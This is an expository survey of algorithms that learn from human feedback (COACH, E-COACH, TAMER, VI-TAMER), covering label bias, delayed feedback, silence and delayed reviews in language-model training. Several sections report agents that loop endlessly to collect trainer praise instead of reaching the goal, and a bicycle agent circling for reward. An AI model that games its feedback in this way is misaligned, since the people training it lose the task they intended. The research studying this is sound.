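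In policy shaping (a term the Advise paper's title uses with a different meaning), the trainer praises a mediocre action while it improves on the agent's current behaviour and criticises it later. The main road earns +4 while the robot always takes the detour and −2 once it always takes the shortcut. If the robot alternates between the two, the main road's label turns negative when the robot takes the shortcut more than two thirds of the time. The ratings of the virtual dog roughly fit this pattern. Feedback of this kind gives the agent a direction to move in even when there are too many possible policies to search.

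MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It puts the trainer's label where a policy gradient has the advantage:

θ ← θ + α · h · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

The fraction is another way of writing ∇ ln π(a|s). If the robot takes each road a third of the time and keeps one number per road, then with α = 1 the scolding cuts the detour's probability from 33% to 16%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which adapts COACH to neural networks, describes the trainer as a critic of the agent's current policy and contrasts this with TAMER, which fits a regression model to the feedback. Basic COACH uses each label once and does not predict the trainer's feedback.

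The convergence argument starts from a standard theorem about the gradient of the expected return:

∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a)

Here ρ is the expected return and d(s) is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits state s. If the agent visits states at this rate, it encounters each state–action pair in proportion to d(s)π(a|s). Dividing by π(a|s) in the update corrects for the fact that it tries some actions more often than others. The average update therefore points along ∇ρ if the label averages

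Q(s, a) − v(s)

for some function v that depends only on the state. With v = 0 the trainer gives action values, and with v = V the trainer gives advantages. In both cases the agent climbs, on average, towards a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change can improve.

Both kinds of label depend on the agent's current policy, so the trainer would have to look inside the agent to label exactly. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that in practice the trainer estimates the policy by watching the agent.

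Some errors in that estimate do no harm on average. Misjudging how often the robot takes each road changes only V, which is the same for all three roads and so becomes part of v(s). The same is true if the trainer compares every action with the ideal instead of with the robot's habits. An error about what the robot does after the junction is more serious. If the main road is worth 8 only when the robot takes the right exit, and the robot usually misses that exit, a trainer who assumes the robot will take it will overrate the main road compared with the other two. The proof doesn't cover this case, and MacGlashan and colleagues leave the difference between the trainer's picture of the policy and the actual policy to future research.

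### Adding the same amount to every label

A trainer who is too generous might add roughly the same amount, b, to every label. In the basic COACH update this has no average effect, because the agent takes action a with probability π(a|s), and the extra terms add up to

α Σ_a π(a|s) · b · ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s) = αb · ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = αb · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. For example, suppose the robot takes each road a third of the time, α is 1 and every label is 3 too high. The excess adds 2 to the shortcut's number when the robot takes the shortcut and subtracts 1 when it takes either of the other two roads. Over three trips, one on each road, the excess adds 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

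The cancellation holds only on average, so a few unlucky trips can still mislead the robot. If the trainer labels the detour with its action value of 4 and α is 0.1, one update raises the detour's probability from 33% to 43%. If the trainer uses its advantage of −3.3 instead, the probability falls to 26%. Over many trips, both kinds of label teach the same preference, but a robot that gets only a few dozen labels could learn to favour a bad route first. The offset must also be the same for every action, since extra praise for the main road alone would teach the robot to prefer it.

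An agent that sums its feedback has no comparable protection. Suppose the trainer of the docking robot gives exact advantages for a robot that always uses the door. The door gets 0, entering the corridor gets −1, and docking from the corridor gets 0. A robot that sums these labels prefers the door, which is correct. If the trainer adds 2 to every label, the door route totals 2 and the corridor route totals 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The robot now prefers the corridor because that route has two steps and so receives the offset twice. In general, an offset of b adds b(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) to a route of n steps and b/(1 − γ) to an endless loop.

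Bahrpeyma restates a classical result that, for an agent that maximizes the sum of its rewards, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, provided that Φ, a number attached to each state, stays fixed over time. This works because, along any route, the amount added for arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it.

Advantages have this form, because on average A(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s). An agent that sums feedback could therefore learn from them if they all referred to one fixed policy. When they refer to the agent's current policy, V changes as the agent learns, and the guarantee no longer holds. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) explain in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the feedback and the policy then depend on each other, so both have to converge together. Q-learning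 worked in their small simulated grid, but they have no proof that it always will.

### Eligibility traces and E-COACH

The basic COACH update credits each label to a single action. The version for robots multiplies the label by an eligibility trace, a fading sum of the gradients of recent actions, so one label also affects earlier actions. This helps when feedback is sparse, but it also changes the label's meaning in the update, because every action now gets credit for later feedback too.

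Shah and colleagues take this to the limit with E-COACH (episodic COACH). Its trace e doesn't fade during an episode, and it multiplies the label at step t by γᵗ:

e ← e + ∇ ln π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α · γᵗ · h · e

Take an episode of two steps with labels h₀ and h₁, and let g₀ and g₁ be the gradients ∇ ln π for the two actions. Leaving out α, the total change is

g₀h₀ + γ(g₀ + g₁)h₁ = g₀(h₀ + γh₁) + γg₁h₁

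The first action gets credit for its own label plus the discounted value of the next label. E-COACH therefore sums feedback over time, as an agent should if the feedback is reward.

This rearrangement, extended to any number of steps, is the core of the convergence proof for reward feedback. On average, the summed rewards equal the action value, so E-COACH follows the same gradient as REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. It converges to a local optimum or to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some small change would improve the policy. The derivation assumes the policy is fixed during an episode, but the algorithm updates it after every step. The difference should be minor if the updates are small.

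The proof for advantage feedback uses the fact that a policy's advantages average to zero in every state. Later labels therefore add noise to an earlier action's credit, but the average credit is still the action's own advantage. The average update is the same whether or not the algorithm sums the labels.

The third proof concerns policy feedback, in which the trainer gives 1 when the action matches a target policy and 0 when it doesn't. Following the target policy earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and every deviation removes a term from this sum, so the policy that earns the most feedback is the target. Shah and colleagues also show that if the learned action probabilities differ from the target's by at most δ, summed over actions and weighted by visits to each state, the loss in true return is at most Wδ. Here W is the largest absolute value the return can take.

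This argument requires a task that never ends, or a trainer who keeps giving 1 per step after the agent reaches the goal. If reaching the goal ends the session, a wrong step loses the agent one reward but prolongs the session, so the agent can collect more. The trainer whose robot paced back and forth instead of coming to her was giving this kind of feedback.

The original COACH has no discount factor γ, so it can learn the wrong behavior when the feedback is reward. In an example from Shah and colleagues, going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 and then nothing. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6. If γ is 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH with a trace that doesn't fade credits left with 14 and right with 10, so the agent learns to go left. A trace that halves at every step would fix this example but not the general problem, because the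 factor γᵗ also gives less weight to decisions made late in an episode, which a fading trace doesn't do.

The table combines these results. Shah and colleagues analysed Q-learning, TAMER and E-COACH for three of the four kinds of label. The condition about endless tasks, the row for action values and the column for COACH without a trace follow from the update rules.

| Trainer's labels | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH without a trace | E-COACH |
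|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Optimal policy | Ignores the future | Ignores the future | Converges |
| 1 for the target action, 0 otherwise | Target policy if the task never ends | Target policy | Target policy | Converges if the task never ends |
| Action values | Counts the future twice | Best action | Best action | Counts the future twice |
| Advantages of the current policy | No proof | No proof | Converges | Converges |

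E-COACH would thus send the docking robot on the longest route if the trainer gave action values as feedback. An algorithm with a long trace is also no longer protected against generous trainers, because it credits earlier actions with the offset on later labels.

### When old praise outlasts the standard behind it

Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. They recommended learning algorithms that update in small steps, so that the model of the trainer's feedback can adjust as those standards change.

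At first the robot always takes the detour, which gets 0 because it is the robot's usual choice. The robot tries the main road once and gets +4, then tries the shortcut once and gets +6, so it adopts the shortcut. When it later takes the main road once more, it gets −2. Its next nine trips by the shortcut get 0 each. Every label is the correct advantage given the robot's habit at the time.

Zhang and colleagues describe TAMER as minimising the squared error over all the feedback so far. If each road has its own estimate, that estimate is the average of the road's labels. The main road averages (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the shortcut 6/10 = 0.6. The agent therefore stops taking the shortcut, which is the best action, even though the trainer never criticised it. A greedy agent would switch sooner, at the sixth zero, when the shortcut's average falls to 0.86.

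One apparent solution is to give recent labels more weight. The simplest way is to use a constant step size, Ĥ ← Ĥ + α(h − Ĥ), with each road's first label as its starting estimate.

| Weighting of labels | Shortcut | Main road | Detour | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | Main road |
| α = 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0 | Main road |
| α = 0.8 | 0.000003 | −0.8 | 0 | Shortcut, barely |
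| Latest label only | 0 | −2 | 0 | Tie between shortcut and detour |

With α = 0.5 the problem gets worse. The shortcut's estimate shrinks on every trip, while the main road's stays at 1 because the robot isn't using it, so the robot switches to the main road at the third zero. The single −2 outweighs the old +4 only when α is above two thirds. But such a large step also wipes out the shortcut's +6. That leaves the shortcut, the best road, almost level with the detour, the worst, whose last label was 0 because the robot was usually taking it at the time. A little noise in the labels could then send the robot back to the detour.

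Labels from any one period rank the roads correctly. They are 6, 4 and 0 at the start, and would be 0, −2 and −6 at the end. The error comes from comparing labels from different periods. If the agent knew the value of its policy at the time of each label, 4 at first and 10 later, it could add that value to the label and recover the road's true value. For the main road, 4 + 4 and −2 + 10 both give 8. But the agent doesn't know its policy's value. Giving recent labels more weight is a good substitute only if the agent keeps trying every road, so that it has a recent label for each, and a greedy agent doesn't keep trying them all.

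The relapse ends if the trainer also gives −2 for the next trip down the main road, because that road's plain average then falls to 0 and the robot returns to the shortcut. TAMER as Knox and Stone wrote it would avoid the problem here, since it skips labels of 0 and the shortcut would keep its average of 6. But praise often fades without disappearing, as it did for the virtual dog that had learned its route. Replacing the nine zeros with labels of +0.1 gives the shortcut an average of 0.69, still below 1. MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on a physical robot, which abandoned a correct action when the praise for it became weaker.

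COACH keeps the shortcut in each of these cases. A label of 0 changes nothing, +0.1 makes the shortcut slightly more likely, and −2 makes the main road less likely. The agent stores no predictions, so old praise for the main road can't make the robot switch to it from the shortcut while the main road is going unused.

Shah and colleagues suggest that TAMER should still choose correctly if its model can keep up with the changing advantages, because the best action always has the highest advantage. A strictly greedy agent would struggle to keep up even with a perfect trainer. It always takes the same action in a given state, and the advantage of an action that the policy always takes is 0, so exact feedback would be 0 whatever the agent did. The labels in the example are informative only because the trainer compares each trip with the robot's habits. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning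 with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) likewise describes policy dependence as dependence on the policies the trainer saw earlier. COACH has less trouble because its policy chooses partly at random, so the robot sometimes takes other roads and gets new labels for them.

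## Late feedback and silence

A chess program may win on move 40 because of move 12, whose consequences took that long to appear, so its learning algorithm has to consider the whole game when it assigns credit. A trainer who praises a robot half a second late creates a much smaller problem. The praise is late because the trainer needs time to see the action, judge it and press a key. Since the trainer has already weighed the long-term effects, TAMER only has to determine which of the last few actions the trainer was judging.

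The faster an agent acts, the harder it is for trainers to label each action. Knox and Stone's Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could easily label each placement. Their simulated car chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, which is faster than anyone can react. As a rough guide, they suggest that people can label each action when actions are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second.

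The distinction no longer holds if the trainer can't see the behaviour or has to wait for its results. If a manager rates a delivery robot only after customers complain, the rating is late for the same reason as the reward for winning at chess, because both have to wait for an outcome. Correcting for the manager's reaction time won't remove that delay.

### Sharing a signal among recent steps

TAMER treats the delay as random, with a probability density f. If a step began b seconds before the signal and ended a seconds before it, the step's share of the credit is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it:

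credit = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

When MacGlashan and colleagues ran TAMER to compare it with COACH, they assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds was equally likely. Suppose each step lasts 0.2 seconds and the trainer presses the key just as a step ends. That step gets no credit, because it began only 0.2 seconds ago and trainers are assumed not to react faster than that. The three steps before it each cover 0.2 of the 0.6 seconds in the range, so they get a third each, and older steps get nothing. If the trainer presses the key halfway through a step instead, the four steps before it get one sixth, one third, one third and one sixth of the credit.

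Researchers have used these shares in different ways. Suppose the trainer presses +1 once and three steps each have a one-third share. The original TAMER compares the +1 with the average of its predictions for the three steps, then adjusts the model to reduce the difference. A later version, which *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* calls delay-weighted aggregate reward, splits the signal and adds 1/3 to each step's label. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), which uses a neural network, gives all three steps the full +1 as their target and uses the shares only to weight the examples.

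The choice matters when a trainer quickly presses the key three times to show strong approval. If the algorithm splits the signals, each step's label rises to about 1, so faster pressing means stronger praise. In Deep TAMER, the target stays at +1, and the agent gets more examples of it.

Whichever version the designer picks, steps next to the intended one get credit they may not deserve. This does little harm if the agent repeats one action for half a second, but more if it changes its action often or the window is long. Warnell and colleagues assumed a delay of anywhere from 0.2 to 4 seconds, which would spread one signal over 19 steps of 0.2 seconds. A density over past delays also can't represent feedback that people give in advance, such as the rewards Sophie's trainers gave to an empty bowl to get the robot to pick it up.

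Nineteen people trained Knox and Stone's simulated car, with their feedback assumed to arrive 0.2 to 0.6 seconds late. Over the first five attempts at the hill, their agents did better on average than a standard algorithm that learned from programmed reward. Knox and Stone didn't compare them with agents that ignored the delay, so the experiment shows that the method works but not how much the credit sharing contributes.

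### A fixed offset and a fading trace

COACH handles the delay with a fixed offset. MacGlashan and colleagues' robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and COACH applied each signal to the decision made six steps, or 0.198 seconds, earlier. That is about the shortest delay they expected, so many signals must have referred to earlier decisions. The eligibility trace covers those cases by also crediting earlier actions.

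Each step multiplies the trace by λ. With λ = 0.95, an action's credit halves every ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 = 13.5 steps, or about 0.45 seconds. An action 0.8 seconds before the signal is 18 steps older than the offset, so it gets 0.95¹⁸, or 40%, of the full credit. With λ = 0.9999, credit takes 6,931 steps, or nearly four minutes, to halve.

The robot's trainer had buttons for +1 and −1 that used the short trace and a button for +4 that used the long one. A short trace suits corrections, because a −1 for turning the wrong way shouldn't count against several minutes of good driving. A long trace lets the trainer reward a whole sequence of actions. For example, the trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then pressed +4 to reinforce the whole trip. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

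Training each behaviour took less than two minutes. A +4 at the end of two minutes gives the first decision about 70% as much credit as the latest, so it also reinforces any mistakes the robot made along the way. It is far more than four times as powerful as a +1, because the weights in the long trace add up to about 3,000 after two minutes and those in the short trace add up to 20. TAMER's shares always add up to 1. The trainer co-wrote the paper, so the demonstration doesn't show whether a beginner would know when to use each button.

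The right offset depends on the task and the person. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* used an offset of one step, just over a second, for agents in Minecraft. A density can account for variation in a trainer's reaction time from one action to the next, which a fixed offset cannot.

### What silence means

A trainer who doesn't press anything may approve, may not care either way, or may have stopped watching. An algorithm can label the silence as zero, ignore it, or try to learn what this trainer's silences mean.

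Labelling silence as zero has no effect in COACH. In TAMER-style regression, it would lower the predicted feedback for a good action when a satisfied trainer goes silent, just as labels of zero made the delivery robot give up the shortcut.

In the main algorithm of Knox and Stone's 2014 article, each step's label starts at zero and stays there if no signal arrives. In their analysis of the simulated car, however, the model updated only when the trainer had given a reward. Zero is the right label if a silent trainer is indifferent, but skipping the update is safer if the trainer may have left. Skipping also discards information if the trainer is silent on purpose.

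Some systems use later feedback to label actions that received none. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022) describes an agent that follows instructions while its user gives positive and negative signals at will. The researchers shifted each signal back 0.2 seconds to allow for reaction time, added up the signals between one action and the next, and kept only the sign. At first they discarded actions with no signal, which left much of the data unused. They then gave each of these actions the label of the next labelled action, if there was one within eight actions. This is reasonable if people comment on whole stretches of behaviour. But if a user watches five good actions in silence and objects to the sixth, all six are labelled negative.

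An agent with a model of the trainer's habits can use silence as evidence, as SABL does with its two silence rates, which it can also learn. But this evidence accumulates quickly. If a trainer is silent mostly when satisfied, and one silence multiplies the odds that an action is right by 2.8, ten silences after the same action multiply them by about 30,000. If the trainer has stepped away, the agent becomes almost certain that whatever it is doing is right, so the model also needs a way to detect when the trainer isn't watching.

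People can also change how they use silence when they learn how the agent will interpret it. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 volunteers watch videos of Pac-Man and press one key for correct actions and another for bad ones. The volunteers were silent 30% of the time on average. They had no instructions about silence in the first round, but the researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone then judged mirror images of the same videos, so the researchers could compare feedback on the same moves.

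Agents using the Advise algorithm learned from each set of labels. The table gives their average score over 1,000 games on two boards.

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

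Agents lost much of the benefit of having a human teacher when the teachers were told that silence meant approval. Advise counts only explicit labels, so it would miss any approval these teachers expressed by staying silent. But the teachers were also told to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, so stricter criticism may explain part of the drop. Cederborg and colleagues conclude that the value of the data depends on both the instructions and how the algorithm interprets the feedback.

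The human teachers without special instructions also did better than the simulated one. The simulated one had only one winning strategy and criticised good moves outside it, while people may have accepted several ways to win.

### When feedback is late, rare or stops

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested late and missing feedback together. Their agent had to navigate an 8×8 maze, starting five squares from the goal. The environment gave a reward of −0.01 per step and +1 at the goal. A simulated observer gave feedback of +1 for each step that brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 for any other step.

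The feedback was on time with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. An agent that treats every signal as immediate applies 70% of them to the wrong step, while one that assumes a delay of one step misapplies 40%. The agents based on TAMER weren't given these probabilities and gave equal credit to all three possible steps.

Arakawa and colleagues compared four methods over 30 runs in each environment. DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, used only the programmed reward. A second agent added the observer's feedback to that reward. Deep TAMER used only the feedback. DQN-TAMER learned one function from each source and chose the action with the highest weighted sum of the two. It weighted them equally at first, then reduced the weight on feedback by 0.01% per step, which halved it about every 6,900 steps.

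Adding the feedback to the reward helped the agent outperform plain DQN when feedback was immediate, but this advantage disappeared when signals arrived up to two steps late. Rarer feedback slowed learning and worsened results, particularly for Deep TAMER. When the observer left after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stagnated while DQN-TAMER kept improving.

That last result is not surprising, since DQN-TAMER could still learn from the programmed reward. DQN-TAMER is useful when a designer has such a reward, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing feedback without one. The observer was also more regular than a person, with the same standard throughout and delays drawn from a fixed distribution. In a separate demonstration, a robot car learned to get through a maze from a real person's facial expressions. The software confused approval and disapproval about 15% of the time.

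### Reviews that return several updates late

In language model training, a review can arrive minutes after the model wrote the answer. The system can store the review with the answer it refers to, but the model may have changed in the meantime. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method for this training, assumes that the reward is available before the next update. Raj (2026), in *Retroactive Advantage Correction*, lists human review, programs that test code and large judge models as sources whose rewards can arrive too late for that update.

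Raj's method starts with a quick, rough score for each answer and corrects it when the slow review arrives. The correction, added to the advantage in the next update, is

δ = w · α · ρ · (slow score − fast score)

The factor w slightly reduces the weight of old reviews, and α is a constant, normally 1. The ratio ρ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it, capped at 1. For example, suppose an answer gets a fast score of 0.2, and 20 updates later a reviewer gives it 0.9. With Raj's settings, w is 0.98. If the answer is now half as likely as before, the correction is 0.98 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.34.

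Raj proves that, under three conditions, the corrections add up on average to the full difference between slow and fast scores. For any given prompt and answer, the capped ratio must average 1 and be independent of the difference between the scores. The weights over all possible delays must also sum to 1. If they sum to 0.85, the corrections recover 85% of the difference.

The condition that the ratio ρ averages 1 is hard to meet. Because ρ never exceeds 1, it can average 1 only if it always equals 1, so the proof is exact only when the model hasn't made any of these answers less likely. Raj acknowledges that the average falls as the model changes. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because if the fast score underrates an answer, training makes that answer less likely, which lowers ρ and shrinks the correction the answer needs.

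The main test used a decision process with three states and two actions, two slow sources of reward and a fixed policy, so ρ was always 1. The method reduced the bias in the policy by a factor of 47.9 compared with using the fast score alone. Waiting for every slow score reduced it by a factor of 27.1 and took 26 times as long. The confidence intervals for the two factors overlap widely (21 to 151 and 20 to 99), so the time saved is clearer than the gain in accuracy. Across five random versions of the small process, the average reduction was a factor of 17.9, and with 20 states and eight actions it was 4.65.

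Raj also tried the correction on 500 stored answers from a language model, using an untrained fast scorer and a trained slow one. With a constant delay of five steps, the error in the advantages fell by a factor of 1.38. With two kinds of variable delay, it hardly changed (factors of 0.96 and 1.02). In all three cases, the corrected advantages were closer in direction to the correct ones. Raj leaves a full training run with PPO to future work.

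*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that repeatedly picks two options and asks which is better. It records 1 if the first option wins and 0 if the second wins. If no judgement arrives within M rounds, the learner also records 0, so silence counts as a vote for the second option. Suppose people prefer the first option 60% of the time but only half of their judgements arrive. The average record is then 0.3, which makes the first option look worse than the second even though people prefer it.

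Wang and colleagues correct this by dividing each judgement that arrives by ρ, the probability of arrival. With ρ = 0.5, each win for the first option counts as 2, and the average returns to 0.6. Dropping the missing judgements would give the same answer for a single pair, but the learner also has to choose new pairs while earlier judgements are pending. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the learner loses by choosing worse options. This limit grows in proportion to M/ρ, so it doubles if half as many judgements arrive in the same window.

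In simulations and on 29 tasks of finding a good prompt for a language model, the correction led to smaller losses than ignoring late judgements or filling them in with the learner's own predictions. The prompt tasks used each prompt's measured accuracy in place of a person's judgement.

The method requires a known ρ and assumes that whether a judgement arrives does not depend on what the judgement is. That assumption may not hold for human raters. Suppose people still prefer the first option 60% of the time but return 30% of the judgements in its favour and 80% of those against it. Half of all judgements arrive, so ρ is 0.5 as before, but the corrected estimate is 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 36%. The learner now prefers the wrong option, and dropping the missing judgements would lead to the same mistake.

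## Tests of agents that add up human feedback over time

Human feedback can mislead an agent that adds it up, even when it arrives on time and refers to the right step, because the agent may collect more reward by repeating a loop of actions with positive total feedback than by finishing the task. Knox and Stone ran six experiments to find out how much harm this does and how to avoid it.

### When a loop is worth more than the goal

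Suppose a loop of k steps pays r₁, r₂, …, r_k and ends where it began. One lap is worth

C = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k

Each lap is worth γᵏ times as much as the one before, so looping forever returns

C(1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + …) = C / (1 − γᵏ)

As γ approaches 1, the denominator approaches 0, so the return from looping grows without limit if the rewards on the loop add up to more than zero. The return from finishing stays finite because the rewards stop at the goal. At γ = 1, an agent that can reach a loop with a positive total reward therefore never finishes, however large the reward at the goal.

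For example, a trainer might give +1 for each step towards the goal, −0.5 for each step back and +5 for entering the goal, which ends the episode. An agent one step away can enter the goal and collect 5, or step back and forward forever for a return of (−0.5 + γ)/(1 − γ²).

| γ | Entering the goal | Looping forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 0.96 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 24.6 |

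The best plan switches from finishing to looping forever when γ rises above about 0.954. Looping a few times and then finishing is never best, because each lap returns the agent to the same state with the same choice. At γ = 0.99, the reward for reaching the goal would have to exceed 24.6 to make finishing the better plan, so a trainer whose key gives +1 per press would need to press it 25 times as the agent arrived. Punishing each step back with −1 would also work, since a lap would then be worth −1 + γ, which is never positive. But the trainer would have to balance every other loop in the task as well.

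Programmers have made the same mistake with rewards they wrote themselves. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto quote Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of an agent that learned to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known failures like this to added rewards that lack the self-cancelling form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A programmer can write rewards in that form, but a person giving feedback by pressing keys can't easily do so.

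### Recorded feedback in mountain car

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone isolated the effect of the discount factor γ by keeping the feedback fixed and changing only how far ahead the agent looks. They used recordings from 19 people who had trained the simulated car to get up its hill. They fitted a model to each person's feedback and used its predictions as the reward for a new agent. Each agent had 4,000 attempts at the hill, with at most 400 steps per attempt. They repeated this for 15 discount factors from 0 to 1.

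At γ = 1, the car failed to reach the top within 400 steps, the worst possible result, with all 19 models. At γ = 0.99, it failed with 18 of them. The agents did learn from the feedback. With every model, the car collected more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, because a car that never arrives has 400 steps in which to collect it. The researchers watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and all five were going in circles. Agents at γ = 1 typically drove well early in training and then quickly got worse, as one would expect if they needed time to discover the loop.

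The original trainers had worked with myopic TAMER agents, so they may have learned to praise each good move as it happened. They might have behaved differently with an agent that looked further ahead, but testing that requires live trainers.

### Live trainers and VI-TAMER

For the live tests, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER, which combines TAMER's model of the trainer with a planning method called value iteration. The agent treats the model's prediction, R̂(s, a), as reward and repeatedly updates the value of every state:

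V(s) ← max over a of [R̂(s, a) + γV(s′)]

The agent took the action with the highest value inside the brackets. It knew the map, so it could work out where each action led. The task had only 30 states, and each step lasted 0.8 seconds, long enough for about 40 sweeps through all the states. The agent's behaviour was therefore close to the best possible for its current model of the trainer. If it did badly at the task, the likely cause was the objective rather than poor optimisation.

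Online workers trained a simulated robot frog to find water in a small maze, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 for each discount factor (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1).

Success fell as γ rose. Robots with γ = 0 were more likely to reach the water all five times than those with γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was too small to detect with groups of this size.

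Of the 42 trainers, 35 (83%) left at least one positive circuit in their feedback. An earlier preview in the same article gives the share as 86.6%, which doesn't match the count. All ten trainers of the myopic robots left a circuit, but it did no harm because those robots never added up their rewards. Half of the trainers who gave more punishment than reward still created a circuit. The seven trainers who avoided one all gave at least 1.6 times as much punishment as reward.

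The trainers who turned negative at high discount factors had good reason to, because robots that looked further ahead needed stricter feedback to succeed. In each group, no robot reached the water if its ratio of reward to punishment was above a certain threshold, and this threshold fell steadily as γ rose. Knox and Stone suggest two reasons why successful trainers punished more at high γ. Generous trainers failed there, which left the strict ones, and some trainers changed their approach when they saw how the robot responded. The second reason fits a finding reported on MIT Media Lab's *Sophie’s Kitchen* page that people change how they reward an agent as they come to understand it better.

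### Why earlier systems looked only a short way ahead

Researchers rarely set γ below 0.9 when rewards are programmed. Knox and Stone found much lower values in systems that learned from people, and got some of the figures by emailing the developers. Cobot used 0.7, Sophie's Kitchen used 0.75 and TAMER used 0. The one apparent exception, the project with 5-millisecond steps, used 0.99, which is equivalent to about 0.2 for the maze's 0.8-second steps.

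Low discount factors keep positive circuits from becoming too attractive. A circuit with an average reward of 0.5 per step is worth about 1.7 at γ = 0.7, 2 at γ = 0.75 and 50 at γ = 0.99, so a modest reward at the goal is enough to outweigh it at the lower values. Knox and Stone were the first to point out this pattern of low discount factors, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, and they give the positive bias of human feedback as a likely cause.

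Trainers have to micromanage myopic agents, because these agents learn which step the trainer likes in each place but not the goal those steps serve.

### Making the task continue after the goal

An agent at γ = 0.99 avoids the goal because the praise ends there. Knox and Stone therefore repeated the maze experiment with one change. When the robot entered the water, it was sent back to the start and continued to receive rewards. They call the original task episodic and the new one continuing.

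In the earlier example, every step on the direct route now gives a reward of at least 1 on every trip, while stepping back and forward averages only 0.25 per step, so heading for the goal is better at every γ below 1. Feedback that is too generous by a constant amount on every step no longer changes the ranking of policies, because no policy ever ends and the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return. A loop with positive total reward can now cause trouble only if it is more rewarding than the trip to the goal.

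This time 107 trainers remained after exclusions, with 20 to 23 in each group. Robots with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, but the four groups with γ below 1 did not differ significantly. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful training of a non-myopic agent by live human reward. As before, the robots that did better had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment, at least for γ up to 0.9.

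The comparison with the episodic version is less reliable because the two experiments used different workers at different times. The change to the task can't affect a robot with γ = 0, but the success rates at γ = 0 still differed between the experiments, though not significantly (p = 0.29).

Knox and Stone then tested whether the robots had learned more than a single route. They used only robots that had reached the water five times in under 300 steps, and started them from ten places off the shortest path. Of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten places within 100 steps. Robots trained at lower values of γ did so less often, though they may also have had less experience of those places.

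In a harder test, the researchers put an obstacle on the shortest path, two cells from the water. The robots had to find another way within 100 steps.

| γ | Robots that still reached the water |
|---|---|
| 0 or 0.7 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

Looking ahead clearly helped, but part of the advantage came from the map, which doesn't help a myopic robot. About half of the robots at γ = 0.99 still failed, possibly because their trainers taught them the route rather than the goal. A high discount factor lets an agent learn the goal from feedback only if the feedback contains information about the goal. Participants described strategies like giving +1 for every step they would have taken themselves and −1 for every other step, which doesn't show why the route is good.

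### When value updates favour nearby states

VI-TAMER can update every state 40 times per step because the task has only 30 states. In a large task, an agent has to choose which states to update, and most algorithms concentrate on those near the agent's current position. Knox and Stone built a version that does this, aVI-TAMER, which simulates possible routes of up to 40 steps from that position and updates the states along them. They compared the two versions in the continuing maze at γ = 0.99, with 22 trainers for VI-TAMER and 19 for aVI-TAMER.

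The median robot first reached the water after 70 steps with VI-TAMER and after 250 with aVI-TAMER. Far fewer aVI-TAMER robots reached it ten times before training ended (p = 0.0001).

Knox and Stone again suspect that the positive bias is the cause. All values start at 0, and praise raises the values of the states that the robot updates most. A corridor where the robot has already received some praise might have a value of 3, while the unexplored corridor that leads to the water still has a value of 0. The robot turns back to the familiar corridor, where further updates raise the value even more. Because the robot never gets near the water, the trainer can't praise it for doing so. Maps of the learned values support this explanation, since many distant states had never been updated.

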